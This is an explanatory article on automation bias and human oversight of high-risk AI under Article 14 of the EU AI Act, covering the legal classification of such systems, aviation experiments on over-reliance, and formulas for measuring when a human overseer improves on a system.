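# Automation bias and human oversight under the EU AI Act

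## Decision-support systems, their human overseers and the AI Act in outline

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and it names automation bias as one obstacle to this. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. The problem predates the Act and is not limited to AI. It can arise wherever an organisation gives its staff automated advice and relies on them to notice when it is wrong.

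### What a decision-support system does

A decision-support system is software that gives information or a recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. For example, it might suggest a diagnosis to a doctor or show a credit score to a bank clerk, who then decides what to do.

Tools that rank job applications are a typical case. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples on how the Act classifies hiring software, describes one that compares CVs and data on skills, education and past placements with a job description or records of earlier hiring. The tool then produces a score for each applicant, a ranking such as a top five, or a label such as "high fit". Recruiters use these results to draw up a shortlist, and may review, overrule or supplement the tool's recommendations.

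Suppose an employer receives 300 applications for one post, and a recruiter works down the tool's ranked list from the top. She can accept a score and invite the applicant in fourth place because the tool put him there. She can also override a score, which means deciding against the system's output. For example, she might read the CV of someone near the bottom, see experience that the tool undervalued, and add that person to the shortlist.

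The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that decision-support software typically determines which data are relevant and draws inferences from them, so a recommendation already contains a series of smaller decisions. A hiring tool may, for instance, have marked an applicant down for a gap in employment. If it learned from the records of a firm that mostly hired men, it may rank women lower, and the recruiter could not tell why from a list of scores alone.

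Decision-support software need not use AI. It can be a program that simply adds ten points for each required certificate, and the EDPS discusses automated systems that follow fixed rules alongside those built on machine learning. The Act covers only AI systems, which Article 3 defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs (reproduced as amended in 2026 in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). These outputs include recommendations as well as decisions, so a tool that only advises can still fall under the Act.

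### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. This person, the overseer, can work at different points in the process, and the job changes a good deal depending on the point.

The recruiter with the ranked list must approve each invitation, but she has less control when the list is long, because applicants whose files she never opens miss out by default. The European Commission describes the same effect in background-check software. It says that where an employer handles many applications, a "high risk" flag may eliminate a candidate before any caseworker has read the file.

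An overseer in a monitoring role watches a system that acts by itself, ready to step in. Another of the Commission's examples is a scheduling system at a retail or logistics company that ranks workers on punctuality, no-shows and customer ratings and allocates their shifts automatically. If the manager who watches it does nothing, the allocation stands. Drivers of partly automated cars also have a monitoring role, but with far less time to step in. The EDPS cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and notes that human judgment helps in such situations only if the operator has time to react and an interface that supports quick intervention.

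A reviewer comes in after the output has taken effect, through a complaint, an appeal or an audit. Large online platforms moderate content this way. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, points to two EU laws, the Copyright Directive and the Digital Services Act, under which software may make the initial decision about a post and a human case handler looks at it only afterwards. The reviewer may have more time than the driver, but the harm may already have happened, and a complaints procedure covers only the decisions that somebody contests. Review can also be a formality. In one of the Commission's examples, a ride-hailing platform uses an algorithm to set drivers' pay and formally has human oversight, but appeals rarely change anything.

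An organisation can use all of these arrangements for the same tool. The recruiter approves shortlists, a manager watches whether the tool's scores for women suddenly drop, and a complaints officer reopens the cases of rejected applicants who object. The EDPS considers real-time supervision, which includes both approval and monitoring, the most consequential because a person can still stop an output before it does damage. In a later checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) calls for formal and fail-safe procedures where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter ones elsewhere.

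### Why lawmakers put a person there

Under Article 14, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). In *Better together?*, the legal scholars Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) trace the different hopes behind this aim through the literature on oversight and fairness.

The most practical hope for human oversight is that people will catch errors and bias. Corrêa and her co-authors give the example of airline passenger screening, where an AI system analyses passenger records but produces only probabilities, so a police officer examines the result before anyone faces further investigation at the border. They list the standard objections that overseers may rely on the system too much, lack the time to judge, or not know enough to challenge a prediction. They conclude that the extra safeguard still seems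 preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view.

Accountability is a separate reason for human oversight. An AI system has no legal personality, cannot compensate a victim and is not deterred by the threat of liability. A doctor who reviews and confirms an AI-generated diagnosis can answer for the treatment that follows. But the EDPS warns organisations against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for what the system does. If a recruiter signs off 300 scores in an afternoon, for example, the organisation could blame the recruiter for errors caused by a badly built tool. Corrêa and colleagues call overseers of this sort "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain".

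Another consideration is dignity, the idea that a person's fate should not rest on a calculation alone. Corrêa and colleagues discuss a closely related idea, empathy: a manager may know that an employee missed deadlines after a death in the family, while a system that tracks performance would register only the missed deadlines. Dignity plays a minor role in the Act itself. Recital 27, part of the explanatory preamble (Council of the European Union, 2024), refers to 2019 ethics guidelines that treat human oversight as part of a wider principle that AI should serve people and respect "human dignity and personal autonomy". The guidelines are not binding, and Article 14 does not list autonomy among the aims of oversight.

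These reasons require different things of the overseer. Someone who approves every output without reading it can still be held legally responsible, but catches no errors and brings no understanding of the applicant's circumstances.

### The Act's risk tiers

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Two years later the Parliament and the Council amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that providers of high-risk systems were meant to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, this delay also pushed back the rules for high-risk systems, which now start to apply in December 2027.

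Under Recital 26, the rules become stricter as the risk that a system can create becomes more serious. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems, the next level, are lawful if they meet a long set of requirements. The Commission's examples include exam scoring, credit scoring, CV-sorting software and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties, such as making people aware that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems are classed as minimal or no risk, and the Act sets no rules for them. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind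 the large chatbots, and its rules depend on what the models can do.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so whether the law requires a human overseer for a given tool depends first on how the tool is classified.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces in its amended form, provides two routes into the high-risk tier. One, through product safety law, applies when an AI system is itself a product, or the safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. Since the 2026 amendment, software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

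The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57* explains that such systems are included because they may appreciably affect "future career prospects, livelihoods of those persons and workers' rights".

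Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exception can apply to systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. It never applies to systems that profile people. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register.

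In the European Commission's hiring examples, software that reads CVs and files their contents in a searchable database is exempt, as is software that schedules interviews or checks a lawyer's bar membership against an official register. The ranking tool is high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision, even though the recruiter is free to override them. Classification also depends on who uses the output. A system that ranks vacancies for a job-seeker and shows the result to nobody else falls outside point 4(a) altogether, although it may do much the same matching.

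These examples are not yet settled guidance. Article 6 gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue classification guidelines, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* was still a draft that summer. A public consultation was open until 23 July, with formal adoption to follow.

### Providers, deployers and overseers

The Act assigns most of the obligations for high-risk systems to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority in professional activity. In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that commissions a ranking tool and runs it under its own name is both. Under Article 2, the Act also applies to providers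 and deployers outside the EU when the system's output is used inside it, so a firm in Texas that scores applicants for a job in Lyon has to comply.

The provider's description of a system matters a great deal because classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", which Article 3 ties to the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. According to *Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must also identify suitable oversight measures before the system reaches the market. The deployer then chooses the overseers. Corrêa and colleagues call them "appointed overseers" and treat them as a separate group, since they work on the deployer's behalf with tools that the provider has largely designed. The recruiter is one of these overseers, and she did not choose the tool or the number of applications she has to get through.

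The arrangement depends on the recruiter's judgment, which lawmakers had reason to doubt from the start. In the background-check example, the European Commission notes that human review is formally part of the process but that in practice the system's output heavily influences who advances. The Commission counts this influence as grounds for high-risk status, which brings a duty of human oversight. The law thus treats some systems as risky partly because people go along with them, and then relies on a person to contain the risk. The EDPS argues that if that person accepts a score mainly because a system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a human formally made it. Article 14 acknowledges this danger by naming automation bias, but its remedy is still human review. Whether that works depends on how often people in the recruiter's position notice that a score is wrong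 and act accordingly.

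## What automation bias is and what it is not

Psychologists first studied how people respond to wrong machine advice in aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the navigation, route planning and fault detection. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning, although other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of these pilots followed the advice, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

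Mosier, who was then working with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, called this pattern automation bias. They worried that cockpit computers, introduced to reduce human error, would create new kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research agreement with NASA, cites joint papers on the subject from 1994 onwards. In a 1998 paper with two co-authors, they defined automation bias as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. In this case, the pilot accepts the computer's message without checking the instruments.

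### Commission and omission errors

A person makes a commission error by acting on a wrong output, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert display falsely indicated an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs.

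An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of an aircraft on autopilot that drifts from its planned altitude. No alarm sounds, and the pilot does not notice that the altimeter reading differs from the flight plan.

### The 1999 experiment

Pilots also miss things when they fly without a computer, so a missed altitude drift does not by itself show that the automation was to blame. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the effect of automation in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999) by giving the same events to people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

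Eighty undergraduates took part, one at a time, on a desktop flight simulator whose screen had four sections. In one, they used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. Another showed the aircraft passing red and blue waypoints on a map. At each waypoint, the student had to press the button of the matching colour, as if radioing a position to the ground. A third held four gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the correct button, or a reset button if three gauges went red together.

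The last section was for the automated monitoring aid, which announced events and gave the student instructions. Half the students had the aid, and the other half used only the map and gauges. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid was highly reliable but not infallible, and that the other instruments were always right.

Each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. The researchers had planted twelve failures in the aid. On six events it gave no message, and on six others it gave a wrong directive that the map or gauges contradicted. It was right on the remaining 88. Skitka reports these averages per student:

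| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed (of 6) | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses on the other events (of 88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed 41% of the events that the aid did not flag, while the unaided students missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong directives. Only one student followed none of the six, and 23% followed all of them.

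The omission result is stronger than the commission result because both groups faced identical events with identical instruments. The commission result has no comparison group, since a student without an aid has no directive to follow. It shows how often students followed a bad directive in this setting. The 3% figure may make the unaided group look slightly better than it was, because the researchers counted any button press during a silent event as noticing it, even if the button was wrong. That group got about 18% of the ordinary events wrong.

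The aid was still useful. Students who had it gave about eleven more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the planted failures, for a net gain of about five. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy might not have noticed the new errors.

Undergraduates who fly a simulator for course credit are not professional overseers. They also had to handle several tasks at once, whereas a recruiter can read one CV at a time. For many years researchers treated automation bias mainly as a problem of divided attention, but Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that also found it in single tasks, such as interpreting heart traces and looking for cancer on scans.

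### Trust and complacency

People can make these errors without trusting computers too much. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as a behaviour, meaning what a person does with the output. Trust is an attitude that influences whether people intend to rely on a system, but they may also rely on it to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a recruiter who thinks poorly of a ranking tool may still work down its list to finish sooner.

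The 1999 experiment shows how much people's attitude to an aid can differ from their behaviour. The aid's directives were right 94% of the time, but when asked afterwards, the students guessed about 82% on average. They had followed most of the wrong directives even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because the operator assumes all is well. It overlaps heavily with omission errors, since a pilot who has stopped looking at the altimeter will not see the drift. Skitka argues that the 1999 results rule out a general tendency towards complacency, because the unaided students stayed alert. This argument works against laziness or boredom as explanations, but it does not exclude complacency that the aid itself causes. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later proposed that such complacency and automation bias share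 a basis in how operators allocate attention.

Commission errors are easier to separate from complacency, because a person can monitor closely and still defer. Jovchevski and colleagues use this distinction to divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting readily available evidence that contradicts it. The authors consider this close to complacency, and plausibly a kind of negligence. In the strong form, people know of the evidence but still follow the system, because they give its output more authority than their own judgment.

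Their account of the Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq war looks like the strong form. The system mistakenly fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had acted on its threat classification even though they had noticed errors in some of its displays.

The 1999 error counts don't show which of the two forms occurred. A student who followed a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked at it and believed the aid instead.

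### Anchoring

Anchoring is the influence of an initial piece of information on a later judgment. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number draws people's estimates towards it. The number can come from a colleague, a price tag or a computer, so anchoring is not specific to automation.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in the same people. 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view.

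The researchers measured automation bias by counting cases in which an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice from the AI. The rate was about 7%. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because people who repeat an estimate after two weeks do not always give the same answer, even without AI advice.

Anchoring calls for a different measure. A common one is the weight of advice, which expresses how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

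weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI suggests 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The weight of advice is the 10-point shift divided by the 20-point gap, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative value means they moved away from it.

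The formula does not include the true answer. If the sample had 50% tumour cells, the pathologist in this example gave a more accurate estimate by moving toward the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway toward advice is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way. In their experiment, which they analysed with a related statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did, and overall performance improved.

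Rosbach and colleagues regard anchoring as a facet of automation bias when people do not adjust far enough away from a faulty output. The two can still occur separately. A pathologist who studies the image carefully but gives an estimate a few points too close to the AI's figure has been anchored despite checking. A clerk who clicks "approve" on a yes-or-no recommendation without reading the file has failed to check but is not anchored, because the clerk makes no estimate that the recommendation could shift.

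### Algorithm aversion and algorithmic bias

People also make the opposite mistake of under-reliance, which means rejecting outputs that are right. In 1997, Parasuraman and Victor Riley classed over-reliance as "misuse" of automation and under-reliance as "disuse". One cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount or avoid a system's advice after seeing it make an error, even if it performs better than people do. Jovchevski and colleagues credit a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and co-authors for the evidence of this tendency. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* lists other causes, including an inflated view of one's own abilities and a general discomfort with automation.

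Because of algorithm aversion, a high override rate is poor evidence that an overseer is vigilant. In the 1999 experiment, a student who ignored the aid completely would have avoided all six wrong directives but lost its help with the 88 ordinary events. A recruiter who once saw the ranking tool recommend a hopeless candidate might start to override it at random, and the high override rate would make the recruiter look independent.

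Algorithmic bias is a fault in the system, as in the hiring tool that learned to rank women lower, while automation bias is a tendency of the person using the system. Either can exist without the other. A careful recruiter may catch a skewed ranking, and a careless one may accept the results of a fair tool that has misread a date. If both are present, the recruiter passes the tool's discrimination on to the applicants. For this reason, *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) observes that automation bias can become legally relevant in discrimination cases, although it is not itself a legal concept.

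### Testing the definition on a clerk

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office receives a fraud score with each application. One application has a high score. She compares the declared income with the payslips, finds nothing that contradicts the score and refuses the benefit. The score was wrong because of a mistake in a tax record that she could not see.

The clerk accepted a wrong output, so most researchers would count this as over-reliance. It is not automation bias, because she did not use the score in place of checking. Jovchevski and colleagues reach the same conclusion because they define automation bias as requiring contrary evidence. On their view, a pilot who follows a navigation instruction may show automation bias only if there is contrary evidence, such as flight instruments that visibly disagree. A misleading memo from a colleague could have led the clerk to make the same mistake,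 and researchers dispute how far wrong advice from AI differs from other wrong information.

If the payslips did contradict the score and she explained the discrepancy away, this would instead be the strong form of automation bias. An auditor would have trouble telling the two cases apart, because in both the office's records show a high score, an opened file and a refusal.

Now suppose the clerk never opens a file and decides by the score alone, and every score so far has been right. Under the 1998 definition, automation bias consists of errors, and she has made none, so she has shown no automation bias. But she will do the same when a score is wrong. If automation bias is a tendency to follow the system instead of checking, she already has it.

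Whether her habit counts as a bias depends on the definition, and Jovchevski and colleagues describe two from philosophy. On the functional view, a bias is an assumption that helps people reach conclusions when the evidence leaves several open, and it is not good or bad in itself. Her shortcut would be a bias in this sense, and one that has served her well. On the norm-theoretic view, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine standard of correctness, so she is biased only if some standard requires her to look, for example because she is supposed to judge each case herself. The distinction also affects what an office should record, because her habit would show up in a log of opened files but not in a count of wrong decisions.

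In a different version, the clerk accepts high fraud scores without checking when the applicant has a foreign name, but reads the file carefully when the name is local. Automation bias alone cannot explain this, because she treats outputs of the same system differently. Her stereotype determines which scores she checks. Researchers who study public officials call this selective adherence. A tester who used only applicants with foreign names would mistake it for automation bias, so the test would have to include wrong scores for both groups and compare how often she accepts them. A warning about trusting computers might not help her much, since she already distrusts the scores that do not fit her expectations.

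Automation bias is harder to identify when people lack time to check a system's output. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error is not automation bias if the person had an unreasonable workload. They apply this to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in the Gaza war to list potential targets. Analysts reportedly spent only seconds on some targets, which another scholar had cited as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that, if the analysts had no real time to verify the targets, the deaths resulted from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

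Not counting reliance under an unreasonable workload as automation bias keeps blame away from people who never had a chance to check. But Parasuraman and Manzey list workload and time constraints among the factors that affect how strong the bias is, so it is odd to say that it disappears once the workload becomes unreasonable. Both descriptions seem partly true of a recruiter with 300 applications and one afternoon. She follows the ranking instead of checking, and her employer has left her little choice.

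### The Act's shorter definition

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act defines automation bias in passing as the possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk AI system, in the text reproduced by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. This applies in particular to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which include both the ranking tool and the fraud score.

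Laux and Ruschemeier call this wording "legally expedient" but "scientifically simplified". It is broader than the 1998 definition in one respect, because the clerk who never opens a file is "automatically relying" on the score whether or not it is right. The provision does not specify whether over-relying means accepting a wrong output or relying on the system more than one has reason to. The clerk who checked and was still wrong has over-relied only in the first sense.

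The definition in point (b) also refers only to "output", so it doesn't clearly cover omission errors. If the fraud tool labels an application "low risk", the label is an output and a clerk can over-rely on it. If the tool only flags suspicious files, she may be relying on the absence of an output when she passes the rest, as the aided students did when they missed 41% of the unannounced events. A court could read "output" broadly. Article 14(4)(a) also helps by requiring that overseers be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies and malfunctions. But a software company that read only the definition in point (b) could easily design against wrong recommendations and overlook missing ones.

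The scientific definitions also compare a person's actions with the other information they could have consulted. The Act's wording doesn't mention such information, even though an overseer who sees only the score has nothing to check it against.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, even though overseers are probably subject to others, such as algorithm aversion and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits one's existing beliefs. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name any cognitive bias.

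Laux and Ruschemeier searched the legislative history for the reason the AI Act singles out automation bias and found little. The term was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. The European Parliament gave a fuller explanation in an opinion, warning that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgment and referring to experiments on the subject. None of this appears in the recitals of the final Act. Laux and Ruschemeier consider the choice of this one bias somewhat arbitrary, and argue that anyone who wants to comply will have to consult the psychological research, because the Act does not explain when relying on a system becomes over-relying.

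## How to tell over-reliance from sensible reliance

A recruiter who accepts 95 of every 100 scores from a ranking tool may be approving them without checking them, or she may have checked each one and found 95 to be right. Her acceptance rate is the same either way, so agreement alone is not evidence of bias. To tell the two cases apart, an observer needs to know which scores were right and, ideally, what she would have decided without the tool.

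### The four outcomes

An output can be right or wrong, and the overseer can accept or override it.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance | Correction, if the replacement is right |

Suppose the tool scores 1,000 applicants and gets 900 right. The recruiter overrides 45 of the right scores and corrects 40 of the 100 wrong ones. She has rejected 5% of the right scores and accepted 60% of the wrong ones. Although she let most of the errors through, her overall acceptance rate of 91.5% (915 scores) looks quite reasonable because it is close to the tool's 90% accuracy.

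The 60 errors she accepted are 60% of the tool's errors but only 6% of all her decisions, so an employer who quoted the smaller figure would make her look vigilant.

Neither rate is much use alone. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, make this point about tests of how well people check an AI's work. A test that counts only the errors caught rewards suspicion, so they propose placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and scoring whether candidates leave them alone. (They are developing a commercial test of this kind.)

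Calculating any of these rates requires knowing the right answer. Researchers can choose cases where they know it, but an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. This also makes over-reliance hard to prove in a legal dispute.

### Recording a judgment before the advice

A clerk who accepts a wrong fraud score might have reached the same wrong conclusion from the payslips alone. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue that it makes a major ethical difference whether the advice led a person to abandon a right answer or the person could not have solved the case alone. They therefore ask people to decide before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

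With yes-or-no decisions, the first judgment, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first judgment already matched the advice, because nobody can tell from those whether the person relied on the system or on themselves. From the rest they calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first judgment was wrong and the advice right

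relative self-reliance = right judgments kept ÷ cases where the first judgment was right and the advice wrong

A negative consultation occurs when a person changes a correct first judgment to match a system's wrong output. Rosbach and colleagues counted negative consultations among the pathologists in their study, following a 2012 review by Goddard and co-authors that proposed them as a measure of automation bias. This measure is stricter than counting every acceptance of wrong advice, because it excludes people who would have been wrong without the advice.

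Recording a person's judgment before they see the system's advice also shows that agreement alone means little. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer. If a recruiter's own view matches the tool's in 80 of 100 cases and she switches in 5 of the other 20, her agreement fraction is 85% but her switch fraction is 25%. Neither measure shows whether switching was wise, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, 20 of which recorded a judgment before the advice.

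The two-step design has its own weakness, because requiring a first judgment forces people to check. The clerk who never opens a file has no first judgment to overturn, so she could never show a negative consultation at work, and she might behave better in an experiment. How much this distorts the results is unclear. In one experiment on predicting re-arrest, accuracy did not clearly differ between participants who saw the algorithm's prediction at once and those who had to make their own prediction first.

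### When an overseer improves on the system

Let p be the system's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and f the share of its right outputs that she wrongly overrides. The final decision is right if the output was right and she left it alone, or if it was wrong and she corrected it:

joint accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

Without her, accuracy would be p. She adds (1 − p)c and takes away pf, so she improves on the system only if (1 − p)c is greater than pf, or

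c/f > p/(1 − p)

The formula assumes that every counted correction is right. In a yes-or-no decision, reversing a wrong answer always gives the right one. But a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis can still replace it with another wrong one. If she spots half of the system's errors and finds the right diagnosis in 80% of those cases, c is 0.4, not 0.5.

In the recruiter example above, the tool is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), and the recruiter corrects 40% of its wrong scores (c = 0.4) and overrides 5% of its right ones (f = 0.05). Joint accuracy is 0.855 + 0.04 = 0.895, slightly worse than the tool's 0.9 alone. Her correction rate is eight times her rate of needless overrides, but it would have to be more than nine times as high to improve on the tool, because the tool gives nine right scores for every wrong one. If she needlessly overrode only 2% of the right scores, joint accuracy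 would rise to 0.882 + 0.04 = 0.922.

A more accurate system makes the overseer's task harder. At p = 0.99 the required ratio is 99, so an overseer who corrects 40% of the errors can override only about four in every thousand right outputs without lowering accuracy. If f were still 2%, she would lower accuracy from 99% to about 97.4%. An overseer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones overrides both at the same rate, so c/f is 1 and she helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) likewise stress in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people complement an AI system only if they can follow its advice selectively, when it is correct.

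In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets of yes-or-no judgments, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases the AI was right and the person's own judgment was wrong, and people took the advice in only 34% of those cases. In another 13% the AI was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those.

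These averages imply that people corrected AI errors in about 10% of all cases and rejected right advice in about 14%. That makes c roughly 0.45 and f roughly 0.18, a ratio of 2.5, when they needed 3.3 to match the AI's accuracy. Accepting every output would have been about 3.5 percentage points more accurate. The calculation is rough because it combines averages from very different tasks, and in some of the datasets people with advice did beat the AI. But measuring only resistance to wrong advice would have made these participants look good, even though their main failing was under-reliance.

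### Errors with unequal costs

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. Let M be the cost of an error that the overseer leaves in place, and W the cost of wrongly overriding a right output. She then does more good than harm if

c/f > p/(1 − p) × W/M

If a missed error does twice as much harm as a needless override, the required ratio at p = 0.9 falls from 9 to 4.5, which makes the recruiter with c = 0.4 and f = 0.05 worth having. If it does 20 times as much harm, the required ratio at p = 0.99 falls from 99 to about 5. But when a needless override is the more dangerous mistake, such as a pilot dismissing a genuine fire warning, the overseer has to be more selective than the simple formula implies.

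The harm an error does and the tool's accuracy both usually depend on the type of output. Suppose 100 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and a tool flags 80 of these along with 80 honest ones. It has made 100 mistakes and is 99% accurate overall, but its accuracy is very different for flagged and unflagged claims. Half its flags are wrong, so for a clerk who reviews only flagged claims, p is 0.5, and the required ratio is 1 if refusing an honest claimant is as bad as paying a fraudster. Any ability to tell an honest claim from a fraudulent one then makes her useful. If refusing an honest claimant is worse, the required ratio is lower still. Among the 9,840 unflagged claims, only 20 are wrong, and a clerk who reviewed those would need a ratio above 491.

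The same considerations apply to a single decision. Peh and colleagues use the standard result that an overseer should override an output when the evidence is sufficiently more likely if the output is wrong than if it is right. If a missed error and a needless override are equally bad, the evidence must be at least p/(1 − p) times as likely, where p is the tool's accuracy. Suppose a recruiter notices a discrepancy in a CV that is three times as likely if the tool's score is wrong as if it is right. If the tool is 90% accurate, the threshold is 9. The discrepancy raises the chance that the score is wrong from 10% to only 25%, so the score is still probably right and she should accept it. If a missed error is five times as bad as a needless override, the threshold drops to 1.8 and she should override.

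This threshold applies to the least convincing case in which she would still act, whereas c/f is an average over all her overrides. She can therefore meet the threshold on average and still make some overrides that do more harm than good.

### Failing to spot errors and failing to act

Two overseers may both miss most of a system's errors for different reasons. One cannot see that anything is wrong, and the other has doubts but lets the output stand. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. Here the signal is a wrong output. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from right ones, and the criterion measures how much evidence she wants before she overrides:

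d′ = z(c) − z(f)

criterion = −½ [z(c) + z(f)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and a high criterion means that she is reluctant to override. The table shows four imaginary overseers of a system that is 90% accurate.

| Overseer | Errors corrected (c) | Right outputs overridden (f) | Sensitivity (d′) | Joint accuracy |
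|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 10% | 0.4% | 1.4 | 90.6% |
| Moderate | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 89.5% |
| Eager | 80% | 29% | 1.4 | 71.9% |
| Guessing | 40% | 40% | 0 | 58.0% |

The reluctant, moderate and eager overseers are equally good at spotting errors and differ only in how readily they act. An inspector who looked only at the share of errors corrected would rank the reluctant overseer last and rate the guessing one as highly as the moderate one. If a missed error is as bad as a needless override, only the reluctant overseer improves on the system. If a missed error is five times as bad, the moderate overseer does best, narrowly ahead of the eager one. Peh and colleagues describe over-reliance as using a criterion that is too lenient towards the AI for what is at stake.

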